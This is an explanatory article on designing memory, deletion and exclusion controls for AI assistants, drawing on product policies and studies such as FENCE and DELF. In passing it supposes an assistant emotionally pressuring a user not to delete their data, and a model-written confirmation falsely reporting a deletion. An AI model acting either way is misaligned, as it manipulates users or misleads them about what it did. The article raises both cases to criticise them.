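The more a list contains, the less likely people are to read it. Kim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in the size of each item. Long items preserve context but take effort to read, while short ones are easy to scan but may not make sense alone. For example, the item "Paris" could refer to a home, a holiday or a person. The original chat makes the meaning clear, but the user may have to read forty messages to find the relevant one.

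Some stored data is unreadable in its raw form, even in small amounts. An embedding may consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the Paris user would learn nothing from seeing them. A useful entry would explain that the system keeps a search index of the message so that it can find the message later. Some systems store facts as a network of linked words, such as "user", "moved to" and "Paris". Kim and colleagues point out that readers may not know where to start in such a network or which direction to follow. A complete list for ordinary users therefore has to describe every kind of stored data in plain words, but it does not have to show the raw data.

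A layered display avoids putting all of this on one page. Kim and colleagues take the idea from the Zettelkasten, which the sociologist Niklas Luhmann used to organise his notes. Because a dense network of notes can overwhelm people, they suggest showing the most relevant ones first and letting readers expand the rest. For an AI assistant, the layers could work as follows:

1. **In the conversation:** a short notice when the assistant saves something sensitive, and links under answers that use stored data.
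2. **On the overview page:** a brief summary of each area, such as work, home and health, with the number of entries behind it.
3. **In the full list:** one line per entry, with search and filters for date, source and whether the user stated the fact or the assistant inferred it.
4. **In each entry:** all seven parts from the Paris example, including the original message.
5. **In the download:** every entry in a format that people can read, with a separate version for software.

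The Paris user might first see "Lives and works in Paris" on the overview page, with a link to four entries covering the move, the new job, the guess about French and the partner's planned arrival in June. The overview is enough for checking the city, but a user who wonders why the assistant keeps answering in French can open the entry that led to it.

For this to work, the top layer has to show what it leaves out. If a summary covers 37 of 46 entries, it should give both numbers and link to the other nine. Users can't act on a vague warning that some details may be missing. Each sentence in the summary should also link to the entries it is based on, or the summary becomes another piece of derived data that people can't trace.

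The order of the entries matters too, because many people won't scroll far. The Reflective Layer offered three views: a diagram linking inferences to messages, a page arranged by category, and a list with the most sensitive items first. Sorting by sensitivity could help people find what they most want to check, but it relies on a model's guess about what they consider private. It could also put a health condition at the top of the screen while someone else is looking. A builder could label such entries "health" and hide the details until the user taps them. Surprise made intrusive inferences much more uncomfortable, so a filter for inferences added since the last visit would also be worth testing.

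The list should also name data that the company won't show in detail. Publishing exactly how a safety filter scored a chat, for example, might help people evade the filter. But the company can still tell users that safety logs exist, what kinds of data they contain and how long it keeps them. Without that entry, a user could read the whole list and reasonably conclude that the company stores nothing else.

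## Designing the delete controls

Once the Paris user has found the entry about their move, they need a way to delete it. The designer has to decide how much one press of the delete button removes and whether people can undo it, and has to explain what remains stored.

### How much to delete at once

*Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the data controls of Character.ai, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Pi between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers tried each assistant signed out, with a free account and, where one existed, a paid account.

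The products differed in how much of a chat users had to delete at once. Character.ai let them delete single messages, and Gemini let them delete a prompt together with its reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI let them delete only whole chats. All six companies promised in their policies that users could delete their data, but Pi had no control for deleting chats. These products have since changed, so the findings are a better guide to the range of possible designs than to what each company offers now.

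A builder can choose from seven main units:

| Unit | When it helps | Effort for the user | Context lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | A detail is wrong or out of date | Low if the fact has its own entry | Little |
| One message | A secret sits in an otherwise useful chat | Finding the message | Later replies may stop making sense |
| One conversation | The whole chat is private | A few clicks | Everything else in the chat |
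| One topic | A subject runs through many chats | Checking what the system has matched | Unrelated items, if the matching is poor |
| One period | Someone else used the account for a day | A few clicks | All useful work from that time |
| One connected source | The user no longer wants the assistant to read their email | Disconnecting it, then removing what the assistant copied | Answers that rely on that source |
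| The whole account | The user is leaving | A few clicks, perhaps with a waiting period | Everything |

Deleting even a single memory can remove too much. Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini created each memory from a single message but could put several facts in it. If a user has since moved to Lyon with the same employer, deleting "User moved to Paris for a new job" would also remove the record of the job, so the user would do better to edit the entry.

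Deleting only a user's message may leave the fact it contained in the AI's reply. If someone deletes a message about their new job in Paris, for example, the reply "Congratulations on the job in Paris!" would still be in the chat. Gemini avoids this by deleting the prompt and reply together, though later messages can still repeat the fact.

Deletion by topic is the hardest control to build. A search for "Paris" would miss a message about an office near the Gare du Nord and might catch one about plaster of Paris. The system should therefore show its matches and let the user deselect any of them before deleting the rest. At the time of the walkthrough, Claude had a simpler version that let people search chats by keyword and delete several together. Li and colleagues also suggest controls for broad categories, such as medical information or professional conversations, because people can't manage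 a separate switch for every detail.

Even deleting an account may not remove everything. In its policy, Character.ai reserved the right to keep a popular public character after its creator deleted their account, but did not define "popular".

### Turning memory off, suppressing a fact and deleting it

Interfaces often blur four actions that have different results:

| Action | What changes | What the system still stores | How Paris could return |
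|---|---|---|---|
| Turn memory off | The assistant stops personalising its answers from memory | The old chats, and sometimes the memories | The user turns memory on again |
| Suppress the fact | The assistant mentions it less or not at all | The memory and the chat | The assistant fails to follow the instruction |
| Delete the memory | The assistant's note is gone | The original message and later mentions | The assistant reads an old chat or makes a new note from it |
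| Delete the source record | The original message or chat is gone | Notes made from it, unless the system deletes those too | The assistant uses a surviving note |

ChatGPT has three memory controls that someone could reasonably expect to do the same thing, though they differ in what they delete. According to OpenAI, turning Memory off leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns Memory on again. When a user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules the information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. "Delete and turn off memory" switches the feature off and erases what the summary displays, but the chats remain.

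Gemini's activity page makes one of these distinctions clear with two options, "Turn off" and "Turn off and delete activity". Character.ai's "Remove" label was less helpful. Li and colleagues found that this option hid a character and its chats from the side panel, but the user could bring them back later.

Suppression has legitimate uses. A user whose father has died may want the assistant to stop bringing him up but keep their chats about him. The button should be labeled "Stop mentioning this", with a note beneath it that the information remains stored.

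Li and colleagues call a control's effect local if it changes only one chat or screen and global if it reaches all the user's stored data. Most controls they tested were local, and they classed only "delete all chat history" as consistently global. Even that label seems too strong, since ChatGPT's saved memories can remain after the chats are deleted.

### Removing the Paris fact from ChatGPT

Suppose the Paris user mentioned the move in the chat "Packing list", uploaded their employment contract and connected a Gmail account containing an email about relocation. ChatGPT also saved a memory and added the move to its summary. Going by OpenAI's instructions and its pages on retention and *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, removing the fact completely takes about six steps:

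1. **Find every copy.** Look through regular and archived chats, the memory page, custom instructions and saved files. It helps to do this before deleting anything, because a memory may be the quickest clue to the chat it came from.
2. **Delete every chat that mentions the move.** This includes later ones, such as "Bakery near the office". The usual 30-day deletion period then applies.
3. **Delete the saved memory.** OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.
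4. **Remove the fact from the memory summary and custom instructions.** "Don't mention this again" isn't enough, because it only suppresses the fact.
5. **Delete the contract from Library or Space, where ChatGPT saves files.** A copy added to a project or a custom version of ChatGPT needs its own deletion, which OpenAI also schedules to finish within 30 days.
6. **Delete the email or disconnect Gmail.** Disconnecting stops future access but doesn't delete chats that have already used the email, so those have to go too.

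The exceptions to the 30-day limit still apply, including court orders like the one in the *New York Times* case.

The user loses context as well as time. To erase one sentence, they must delete the whole packing list, plus any advice in the other chats that they wanted to keep. They also have to find the copies themselves, although the company's software could search for them more easily.

OpenAI warns that deletions and memory updates can take time to spread through its systems. If ChatGPT recommends a Paris bakery the day after a user deletes what it stored about Paris, the user can't tell whether the deletion is still in progress or they missed a copy.

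### How Gemini and Claude differ

Gemini lets people delete one item, a day, the last hour, a custom period or everything. It also connects chats and memory more simply than ChatGPT does. Google says that deleting a past chat stops Gemini from using it to personalise answers. Instructions that the user asked Gemini to save are separate and stay until the user deletes them.

Google says that deleting a Gemini Live voice conversation also deletes its audio, transcript, videos and shared screens. In the Alexa case, the FTC accused Amazon of keeping the transcripts of deleted recordings. Deleting a shared Gemini chat leaves its public link working, so the user has to delete the link separately on another page. In the walkthrough, deleting a shared ChatGPT conversation also disabled its link. But if someone has already continued the conversation in their own ChatGPT account, deleting the original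 or its link doesn't remove their copy, because ChatGPT saves the full exchange in that account.

A deleted Gemini chat disappears immediately, but some data can remain for longer and less predictable periods. Google warns that if a user deletes an email or photo in a connected app, Gemini's answers may not change until days later. Google also keeps some usage data, such as how often a person uses Gemini, until they delete their Google account.

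People can shorten the automatic deletion period from 18 months to three, or turn off the Keep Activity setting. With Keep Activity off, Google still stores new chats with the account for 72 hours.

Claude's users can edit or delete items in its memory, as Bonifacic explains in *How to edit Claude's memory* (2026). Deleting a topic file about work could remove the employer and job title along with the move, so editing one line loses less information. As in ChatGPT, the Paris user would have to delete the original chat separately.

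Claude's retention periods also depend on whether the user has allowed training, a choice they may have made long before pressing delete. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* (Christakis, 2026) describes a provider whose storage period rises from 30 days to five years if the user allows training, though deleting a chat overrides the longer period. The five-year figure matches Anthropic's policy. Someone who agreed to help improve the model may not realise that they also agreed to much longer storage.

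When a person deletes a chat, the delete dialogue should let them choose whether to also delete the memories the assistant formed from it. Someone clearing out old chats may want the assistant to keep what it learned, but someone erasing a secret almost certainly wants the memories deleted too.

### Typed commands such as "forget this"

ChatGPT and Gemini also accept requests in ordinary language, such as "Forget that I moved to Paris." People can make these requests by voice and don't have to search through settings. But "forget" could mean any of the actions in the earlier table, and the user may not know which one the assistant carried out. Li and colleagues argue that such commands can make people feel more in control while leaving them less able to predict or check the result.

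Ellis typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats" into the editing box for Gemini's summary. A pop-up confirmed the change, and Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it retained the fact that Ellis had changed something about cats.

A note about the change could reveal what the user wanted forgotten. This hardly matters for a fact about cats, but it would for a request like "Forget that I'm pregnant". The command is also a new source record containing the fact the user wants to erase. A system that handles typed deletions should therefore delete the command too, or at least keep it out of memory and search.

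Li and colleagues propose that the assistant ask what the user means when a request is ambiguous, confirm the action before carrying it out, and offer partial deletion. It should also answer questions such as "If I delete this, will it still be remembered later?" They would also let people use typed commands for other controls, such as asking the assistant not to use a chat for training.

The study can't show how often people misunderstand "forget", because its experts inspected interfaces and didn't test them with users. But a builder can avoid much of the risk by making a typed request open the same dialogue as the delete button. Ordinary software should then find the matching items, delete them and report the result, because a confirmation written by the language model could report a deletion that never happened.

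### What people think deletion does

Many users expect more from deletion than assistants provide. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used an AI assistant at least monthly. The researchers showed participants unbranded mock-up settings screens and asked what they thought would happen, and when, if they deleted all their chats or their account.

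Of the respondents, 90% expected to lose access to a deleted chat immediately, which is how ChatGPT works. But 76% also expected the chat to be permanently deleted immediately, and another 12% expected this within days. Fewer than 7% chose weeks or months, the range that includes a 30-day limit. Expectations for account deletion were similar, with 71% expecting the company to erase their chat history immediately.

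About 43% thought that deleting their chats would also remove patterns the model had learned from them, either immediately or within days. About 47% correctly answered that this would never happen.

Deletion was the most common of the eight privacy measures in the survey, yet only 31% of participants had ever deleted their chat history. Around half hadn't known they could. Many people would therefore never see a clearer deletion dialogue, though it would help those who reach it.

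The survey asked about chats and accounts, not saved memories, which people may understand even less. The mock-ups also gave little explanation, so people might have more accurate expectations of real products with better wording. During Li and colleagues' walkthrough, ChatGPT's delete dialogue included the useful line "To clear any memories from this chat, visit your settings." Gemini's equivalent listed the prompts, responses and feedback that would be deleted, but didn't include a warning that saved information would stay.

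### Hidden and manipulative deletion flows

Research on websites found some of these problems before assistants like ChatGPT existed. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Habib and colleagues. Its title quotes a participant who called the search for privacy controls "a scavenger hunt". People had trouble finding the right settings page and understanding the choices on it. Unclear labels and missing feedback left them unsure which action would delete their data.

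Schaffner and colleagues studied account deletion on social media and dark patterns, which are designs that steer people towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Malki and colleagues adapted that study's questions about when data disappears. Findings from older services don't show how common these designs are in AI assistants, but AI companies have a similar motive to use them. Stored chats can improve their models, and an assistant that has stored a lot about someone is harder to leave.

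Some manipulative designs would be the same in an assistant as on a website. A company could bury deletion three menus deep, make "Keep my memories" a bright button beside a faint grey "Delete", or ask for confirmation four times. An assistant could also try to talk the user out of deleting. If someone types "Delete everything you know about me", a reply about how much the assistant has enjoyed getting to know them would put emotional pressure on them over a simple request. The reply should give the facts about the deletion without appealing to the user to stay.

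A company can also discourage a privacy choice by taking away unrelated features from people who make it. Google says that turning off Keep Activity makes Gmail, Calendar, Maps, Photos and several other services unavailable in Gemini. The same setting controls whether future chats appear in the user's history and whether Google can train on them. Someone who objects only to training must also give up the history and access to those services in Gemini, or remember to use temporary chats. Separate settings would give people a fairer choice, though there may be technical reasons for combining some of these controls.

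Builders can quickly check a delete control by comparing the effort of deleting with the effort of saving. ChatGPT can save a fact automatically, while removing it may take all six steps above. Some difference is unavoidable because a careless deletion can destroy valuable work, and extra steps are justified when they prevent such deletions.

### Confirmation and undo

In *Privacy by design means what it says on the tin*, Belshaw describes a complaint from a paying ChatGPT subscriber who lost years of work with a single click. The loss followed a change to data-sharing settings, and OpenAI replied that it could not recover the chats. The subscriber had expected a warning that the deletion was irreversible and a limited time to recover the work.

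Any setting that deletes data should therefore have "delete" in its label, as Gemini's "Turn off and delete activity" does. The amount of confirmation should depend on how much the user could lose. Deleting a single memory needs only a brief "Undo" message afterward, because people who saw a dialogue for every small correction would learn to click through without reading. Deleting a whole chat needs a confirmation dialogue that names the chat. Before deleting all chats or an account, the company should offer a download of the data and ask the user to sign in again.

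If users can undo a deletion, the deletion can't be permanent right away, because the company can restore only data it still has. A 30-day recovery period would help a subscriber who lost years of work. But it could endanger someone who deleted a chat about leaving an abusive partner, if the partner can get into the account and restore the chat.

Under its current policy, OpenAI may keep a deleted ChatGPT chat for up to 30 days but won't restore it during that time. Users therefore get neither immediate erasure nor a way to undo an accidental deletion. The policy does protect someone whose partner has access to their account, since nobody can recover the chat through ChatGPT or customer support.

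A builder can offer two delete options instead. The standard one would move the chat to a "Recently deleted" page for seven days, where the user could restore it after signing in again. The other would skip this page for people who need the chat to disappear at once. In both cases, the assistant must stop using the data immediately, including for search and memory updates. The seven days should count towards the promised deletion deadline so that the undo feature doesn't lengthen storage.

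### Progress status and receipts

Deletion takes weeks, so the message "Deleted" is too simple. A status page could show when the assistant stopped using the item, when the company removed it from its main systems and when the last backup will expire. Like California's DROP platform, it could report on each part separately, in this case chats, memories, files and connected apps.

This would help the user who sees another Paris bakery the day after deleting the fact. If the page shows that the memory update is still running, they can wait. If it shows that the update has finished, they know to look for another copy or report a fault.

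A deletion receipt gives people something to refer to if the information reappears. It should include the date, the number and type of items, the deadline, and anything the company is keeping and why. It shouldn't repeat the deleted information. "One saved memory from 3 March 2026" is enough. "Moved to Paris for a new job" would put the fact back into the account, or into an email inbox the assistant can read.

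A deletion receipt records what the company says it did, but it can't prove that every copy is gone. The system should issue the receipt only after each part of the deletion has reported success, and should show the user any part that failed.

### Wording for a delete dialogue

The dialogue below is for the Paris user. Its dates and retention periods are invented. The box for deleting the original chat starts unticked because ticking it would also remove the packing list. The two delete buttons should be the same size and colour. A company should use this wording only if its systems work as described.

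> **Delete "You moved to Paris for a new job"?**
>
> **This will delete:**
>
> - this saved memory
> - the assistant's guess that you speak French
> - the line "Lives and works in Paris" in your summary
>
> ☐ Also delete the chat "Packing list" (42 messages), where you told us this. You will lose the packing list too.
>
> **This will stay unless you delete it separately:**
>
> - the chat "Bakery near the office", which mentions Paris (open)
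> - one email in your connected Gmail account (open)
>
> **What happens when:**
>
> - **Now:** The assistant stops using everything you delete here.
> - **Until 12 December 2026:** You can restore it from Recently deleted, unless you choose to delete without undo.
> - **By 4 January 2027:** We erase it from our systems and backups.
>
> **What we can't delete or may keep:** If our safety checks flagged the chat, we keep a copy for up to two years. Models we have already trained on the chat will not change.
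>
> [Cancel] [Delete, with 7 days to undo] [Delete without undo]

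## Keeping chosen information out of memory

The Paris user would have less to delete if the assistant had never made its own note of the move. Some designers therefore prefer to control what enters memory.

*What should AI forget?* mainly argues that information can be useful for one answer without being worth keeping. The study asked people about things they had told an assistant and later wanted it to forget. Some had needed relationship, sexual-health or legal advice, which they couldn't get without giving personal details. Others had typed while distressed, short of sleep or drunk, and had shared more than they intended. Advice to share less would not have helped either group much. Deleting the information afterwards often failed to reassure people, because they couldn't tell whether it had worked.

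Designers have tried five main ways to limit what an assistant remembers:

| Control | When the user has to act | What it limits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat | Before the first message | New memories from that chat | It can't help someone who has already typed a secret into a regular chat |
| Automatic expiry | Once, in the settings | How long the company stores data | The assistant can use the data until it expires |
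| Project-only memory | Once for each project | Facts moving between projects | The fact remains available inside its project |
| Default exclusion | Never | Memories on topics the company considers sensitive | Users may consider other topics sensitive |
| Standing rules | Once, during setup | Memories on topics the user chooses | Software has to recognise those topics |

### Temporary chats and expiry

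According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat doesn't create or update memories, and OpenAI doesn't use it to improve its models. ChatGPT can still use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes a regular chat. ChatGPT may then use it for memory, and OpenAI may use it for training if the account's settings allow it.

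Claude has a similar incognito mode, and it also lets people turn memory off for a single chat. Unlike an incognito chat, a chat with memory off stays in the history, where Anthropic says Claude can still find it when searching from another conversation. If the Paris user had mentioned the move in such a chat, it could come up again.

People have to choose these modes at the start, often before they know what they will say. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced locked chats in October 2026, which let people decide after a conversation has started. Locking hides the conversation from the history and search, and ChatGPT doesn't use new messages in it to personalise regular chats. But OpenAI warns that locking doesn't remove anything already stored in ChatGPT's memory.

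Automatic expiry requires less foresight. Google's default for Gemini is 18 months, and users can choose three months, 36 months or no expiry instead. OpenAI has no equivalent for personal ChatGPT accounts.

Deleting a Claude chat manually doesn't normally remove the memories made from it, and neither does letting the chat expire. Some organisations' retention periods also cover memories, but the period restarts each time an entry is updated. An entry about Paris that Claude keeps updating could therefore last much longer than the message it came from.

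### Separate memories for separate projects

People may want an assistant to use a fact in one conversation but not in another. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the US who used AI assistants or had cut back on them. Memory saved participants from explaining their needs repeatedly, but it also carried information about their disabilities into conversations where it didn't belong. For example, a diagnosis mentioned in a question about medication might reappear in a conversation about dinner.

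One option is to give each project its own memory. ChatGPT added this option in August 2025, and Willison, in *ChatGPT release notes*, welcomed it as a long-wanted way to control which old conversations ChatGPT uses. Chats in a project with project-only memory can draw on one another, but no information passes between the project and the user's other chats. The Paris user could plan a search for a better job in such a project without ChatGPT mentioning it while helping with an email to their current boss.

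On most plans, however, a new project shares information with outside chats by default. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that people can switch an existing project to project-only memory, and that ChatGPT then removes the project's information from memory used elsewhere. The removal can take a few hours. People have to change each project individually and can't view a list of what a project's memory contains.

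Claude's projects are also only partly separate by default. A project can't use another project's memory, but it can use the memory from the user's general chats, and those chats can use the project's. The user has to turn off "Use account memory" to separate them fully.

Projects suit people who already sort their work by project. Sorting every remark would be much more tiring. Taheri and colleagues discussed a switch for each statement with eight participants, and four said they didn't want one. Participants preferred to control where information could go, how long it was kept, where it came from and who could see it.

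### Leaving out sensitive topics by default

In August 2026, Anthropic began excluding some topics from Claude's memory unless the user opts in. These topics include health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity. The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice with the option to turn sensitive topics on. If the user does so, Claude saves them from then on but doesn't add anything from earlier chats. Turning the setting off removes the sensitive items Claude has saved.

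Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even at the user's request. A single switch controls whether it can remember other sensitive topics. Anthropic gives the example of a user who wants Claude to remember a gluten allergy when suggesting recipes. The drawback is that turning on the switch would also allow Claude to remember this user's politics and religion.

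The same update made Claude save memories during a chat instead of summarising it afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* objects that this removes a pause in which someone might have decided the conversation wasn't worth keeping. The default exclusion helps only with the topics it covers.

OpenAI relies more on the model's judgement. According to OpenAI's *Your year with ChatGPT*, the company trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. This training does not guarantee that such information stays out of memory, since Dash and colleagues found health details in saved memories. Anthropic's filter may work better, but the company's help page gives no error rate.

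### How FENCE lets users set the rules

A company's list of sensitive topics won't match every user's. In October 2026, *What should AI forget?* introduced FENCE, a prototype that lets people choose which kinds of information to keep out of memory and applies their choice to every later conversation.

To decide what the choices should be, the researchers surveyed 146 people in the US who had wanted an assistant to forget something. These people described 179 incidents, without repeating the sensitive details. The researchers sorted the incidents into 15 categories:

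- identifying details, such as names, addresses and usernames
- health
- money
- legal and administrative proceedings, such as a lawsuit or an immigration case
- professional identity and career risks
- sex, reproduction and intimate bodily matters
- romantic relationships
- family and other close relations
- conflicts with friends, colleagues or neighbours
- vulnerable emotions, such as shame or loneliness
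- negative self-image
- trauma and other severe life events
- stigmatised or taboo activities, such as drug use
- cultural and ethnic background
- ideological beliefs, including religion and politics

Fifty extra participants, recruited as a check, contributed the last 36 incidents, and no new category appeared in them. The list includes topics that Anthropic doesn't name, most clearly vulnerable emotions, negative self-image and personal conflicts. It also makes finer distinctions within ordinary subjects. Someone may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job without their employer's knowledge.

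All 15 categories are on by default, and the user can turn any of them off. A language model checks each user message for the protected categories. If it finds one, FENCE changes the state of the whole conversation and names the category in a banner above the message box. For example, a message that describes a breakup and asks whether to seek medical help would trigger the categories for vulnerable emotions, romantic relationships and health.

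A conversation can be in one of three states:

- **Vanishing:** FENCE keeps the conversation out of memory and deletes it after a countdown. The default is 24 hours, which the user can extend to three days or a week.
- **Protected:** The conversation stays in the chat history but doesn't enter memory.
- **Normal:** The assistant can save memories from the conversation as usual.

FENCE puts a conversation with protected information into the Vanishing state automatically. The user can then change it to Protected or Normal.

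### What happened when people tried FENCE

The researchers compared FENCE with ordinary memory settings in hour-long sessions with 15 people, who each used both versions of a test assistant in varying order. Each person received a fictional scenario based on something they had once wanted an AI to forget. Participants sent a prepared message, then took whatever steps they liked to keep the assistant from retaining the information.

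With the ordinary settings, only three people found the memory page. Seven asked the assistant to forget, delete or stop retaining the information, and two deleted the conversation. One of the seven was trying to remove a phone number. The assistant said it had forgotten the number, and it couldn't recall the number when tested. But the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

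FENCE received better median ratings on all four measures:

| Measure | Ordinary settings | FENCE | People who rated FENCE better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (1–7) | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 of 15 |
| Trust in memory management (1–5) | 3 | 4 | 10 of 15 |
| Interpretability, or how well people understood what memory would do (1–5) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 of 15 |
| Mental effort (1–9, lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 7 of 15 |

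The difference in mental effort was not statistically significant. In interviews, people said that with FENCE they did less work to monitor what the assistant remembered, but had to think about which categories to protect and when to make exceptions.

The gain in interpretability may be partly due to FENCE's setup screens, which explained how protected and normal conversations differ. The trust score measures people's impressions after a short session, so it can't show that FENCE deserved their trust.

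### How often the classifier is wrong

FENCE works only if its model recognises the protected categories. To test this, the researchers assembled 1,300 messages, and three of the researchers judged whether each category applied to each message. This produced 19,500 yes-or-no decisions, and the majority view served as the correct answer.

Of the four models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest recall, catching 94.4% of the cases in which a category applied. Its precision was lower, as only 66.4% of the cases it flagged were correct.

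Suppose a category applies in 1,000 cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash would catch 944 and miss 56. It would also raise about 478 false alarms, so about a third of its flags would be wrong. The prototype used a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which can run on a local computer. With recall of .817 and precision of .682, it would miss 183 cases and raise about 380 false alarms.

A false alarm can deprive the user of useful personalisation. If the Paris user asks for help writing to a landlord about a broken boiler, the model might misclassify this as a legal proceeding. The assistant would then not remember that the user wants letters in simple French. FENCE would also delete the draft letter after 24 hours, unless the user noticed the banner and changed the conversation's state.

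The researchers defend a cautious default because people can add missing information to memory later, whereas unwanted memories are harder to undo. Several participants accepted some overprotection for this reason. The argument is weaker for the Vanishing state, because there may be nothing left to add once the countdown ends.

These figures don't measure how many conversations FENCE would exclude by mistake. A wrong label makes no difference if another protected category applies, because the conversation would be excluded anyway, and the model has more chances to make an error in a long chat. Everyday chats probably contain less sensitive material than the test set, where a category applied in about one in ten decisions. If a category applied in only one in fifty, the same error rates would make about three quarters of Gemini's flags wrong, though requests for recipes or code may be easier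 to classify.

Some of the apparent errors come from unclear categories. The researchers disagreed about whether a severe workplace injury counted as a traumatic life event, and all four models did much worse on decisions the researchers had disagreed on.

### Objections to FENCE's rules

One participant pointed out that a long-running chat can hold months or years of unrelated work, so a single sensitive remark shouldn't exclude all of it. Another suggested redacting only the identifying details. The researchers chose to exclude whole conversations because this preserves context for the current answer and gives users a clear boundary. They accept that excluding a smaller part would sometimes be better. In the prototype, a user who wants to keep the rest of the chat in memory has to change it to Normal, which also lets in the sensitive remark.

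Fiction creates another problem, because FENCE would treat a character's traumatic past as sensitive even when a novelist wants the assistant to remember it. The researchers consider this a correct classification that needs an exception, because the model is meant to recognise the topic, not to guess what the user wants remembered. That is reasonable, but a novelist would have to make the same exception in every new chat about the book or stop protecting the category altogether.

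An allergy is sensitive health information that can be dangerous to forget. The researchers use this example to distinguish recognising a topic from deciding what to do about it. They propose combining standing rules with exceptions for particular facts, but the prototype allows exceptions only for whole conversations. For now, the user could save the allergy from a separate chat set to Normal.

The study was also too small and short to show how people would use FENCE over time. The researchers treat the ratings as evidence of how these 15 people reacted to two prototypes, and call for longer trials. But they also argue that protection did not reduce usefulness, because participants said FENCE met their requirements better than the ordinary settings did. An hour is too short to test this, since people notice missing memories when they have to explain something again weeks later.

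### What these controls don't cover

A company can still store and use information that a user keeps out of an AI system's memory. OpenAI may store a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, or longer under a court order. Google uses Gemini chats to protect its users and the public, with help from human reviewers, even when the Keep Activity setting is off (Google, 2026). ChatGPT may also use information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, regardless of the user's memory settings.

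Memory and training need separate controls too. Locking a ChatGPT conversation doesn't change whether OpenAI can train on it. FENCE's scope excludes training, access by company staff and data breaches. Its prototype checks messages on a local computer but sends them to Google's Gemini service to generate replies, so Google receives the information that FENCE keeps out of memory.

Information can also enter memory through connected apps. FENCE checks only what people type, so it wouldn't check the relocation email in the Paris user's Gmail account. If a chat has used someone's linked financial accounts, Claude isn't supposed to save anything from it to memory or search it later. A custom version of ChatGPT can also send data from a temporary chat to another company, which may keep it for longer than 30 days.

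The FENCE paper recommends applying the user's rules to everything about to enter memory, including emails and files. It also recommends recording where each memory came from, so that the system can recheck the memory if its source or the rules change.

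## Making a deletion reach copies and derived data

A record of where each memory came from also helps with deletion. When the Paris user presses the button, the company's software has to find the routine copies that any large computer system makes of a message, as well as the replies, memories and summaries that the assistant wrote from that message. Anything it misses can leave residue, which is deleted information that someone can still recover from surviving copies or derived data.

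### Marking a record as deleted

Many databases respond to a delete command by marking the record as deleted. Later searches skip it, but the data stays on the disk until a cleanup process overwrites it. Programmers call this a soft delete. It is fast and easy to reverse, so it suits a "Recently deleted" page. The assistant can't use a marked record as long as every part of the product checks the mark. But the company still has the data, and anyone who copied the disk would have it too.

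Search indexes for embeddings often keep deleted entries on disk. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) examines HNSW, the most common structure for finding similar embeddings quickly. An HNSW index links each embedding to its nearest neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the closest match. To keep searches fast, databases built on HNSW flag an embedding as deleted and leave the index file unchanged. One HNSW index in the FAISS software library has no delete function. The paper describes flagged embeddings as still reconstructible, so they count as surviving copies. A company could truthfully report that its database returns no record for an item while the item's embedding is still on disk. A builder can remove these embeddings by regularly rebuilding the index from the remaining records, and can count the wait for a rebuild towards the promised deletion deadline.

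Splitting data between several databases can also leave deletions incomplete. Early versions of the voice assistant *REMORA* kept its records in one database, its embeddings in a second and the links between memories in a third. If a deletion failed in any of them, the assistant could still retrieve the memory through that database. The developers moved everything into a single database, where one operation removes a memory with its embedding, tags, links and citations. If any part fails, the database cancels the whole operation, and the software can try again.

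Caches, the copies a system keeps so that it can respond faster, are easy to forget because they are supposed to be temporary. Lin and colleagues cite research on summaries, plans and cached working data that stay active after a system has deleted the stored record. For example, the Paris user might delete a memory on their phone while a chat is open on their laptop. If the laptop chat loaded the memory when it started, the assistant could keep recommending Paris bakeries until the chat reloads.

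### Logs, backups and destroyed keys

Some storage makes it impractical to delete a single item. Companies often write logs in chronological order, in files so large that finding one person's entries would be very slow. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020), a paper about Facebook's deletion system, describes three ways around this. A company can keep all such data for only a short time, anonymise it, or encrypt it with a key that it can delete separately.

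Destroying an encryption key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including copies in backups that nobody can edit. Facebook used this method for the logs that let it reverse a mistaken deletion. Its policy allowed it to keep these logs for 90 days, but the underlying storage systems made their own backups, which could have lasted longer. Facebook therefore encrypted the logs with a key that changed daily, held each key only in memory and discarded it after 90 days.

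What a company can erase this way depends on what each key covers. A key for each day makes log entries expire by date, and a key for each user lets the company erase a whole account. Erasing only one sentence about Paris would require a key for each message, but the assistant's summary would still be readable because it has a different key. The company also has to make sure it has no backup of the key.

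Facebook's policy allowed up to 90 days to complete a deletion and another 90 for ordinary backups to expire, or about six months in total. A company that restores a backup during that time has to repeat the deletions, as the EDPB expects. Lin and colleagues' definition of a correct restoration also requires it to respect all later deletions and withdrawals of access. Repeating the deletions requires a list of them stored outside the backup, because restoring an old database would also restore the old version of any list inside it. The list should contain item numbers and no deleted text.

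### How Facebook checked its deletions

Facebook had to deal with scattered copies of data long before AI assistants had memories. Its products stored tens of thousands of types of data across several systems, and none of these systems ensured that deleting an item in one also removed references to it in another. For example, a link between an account and a deleted video could still reveal who had watched it. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues call such leftovers dangling data.

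DELF, the system Facebook built to prevent this, largely replaced hand-written deletion code with labels. When developers create a new type of link between two items, they have to choose what happens to the second item when someone deletes the first:

- **Deep:** delete the second item too.
- **Shallow:** delete only the link.
- **Refcount:** delete the second item once the last item linking to it is gone.

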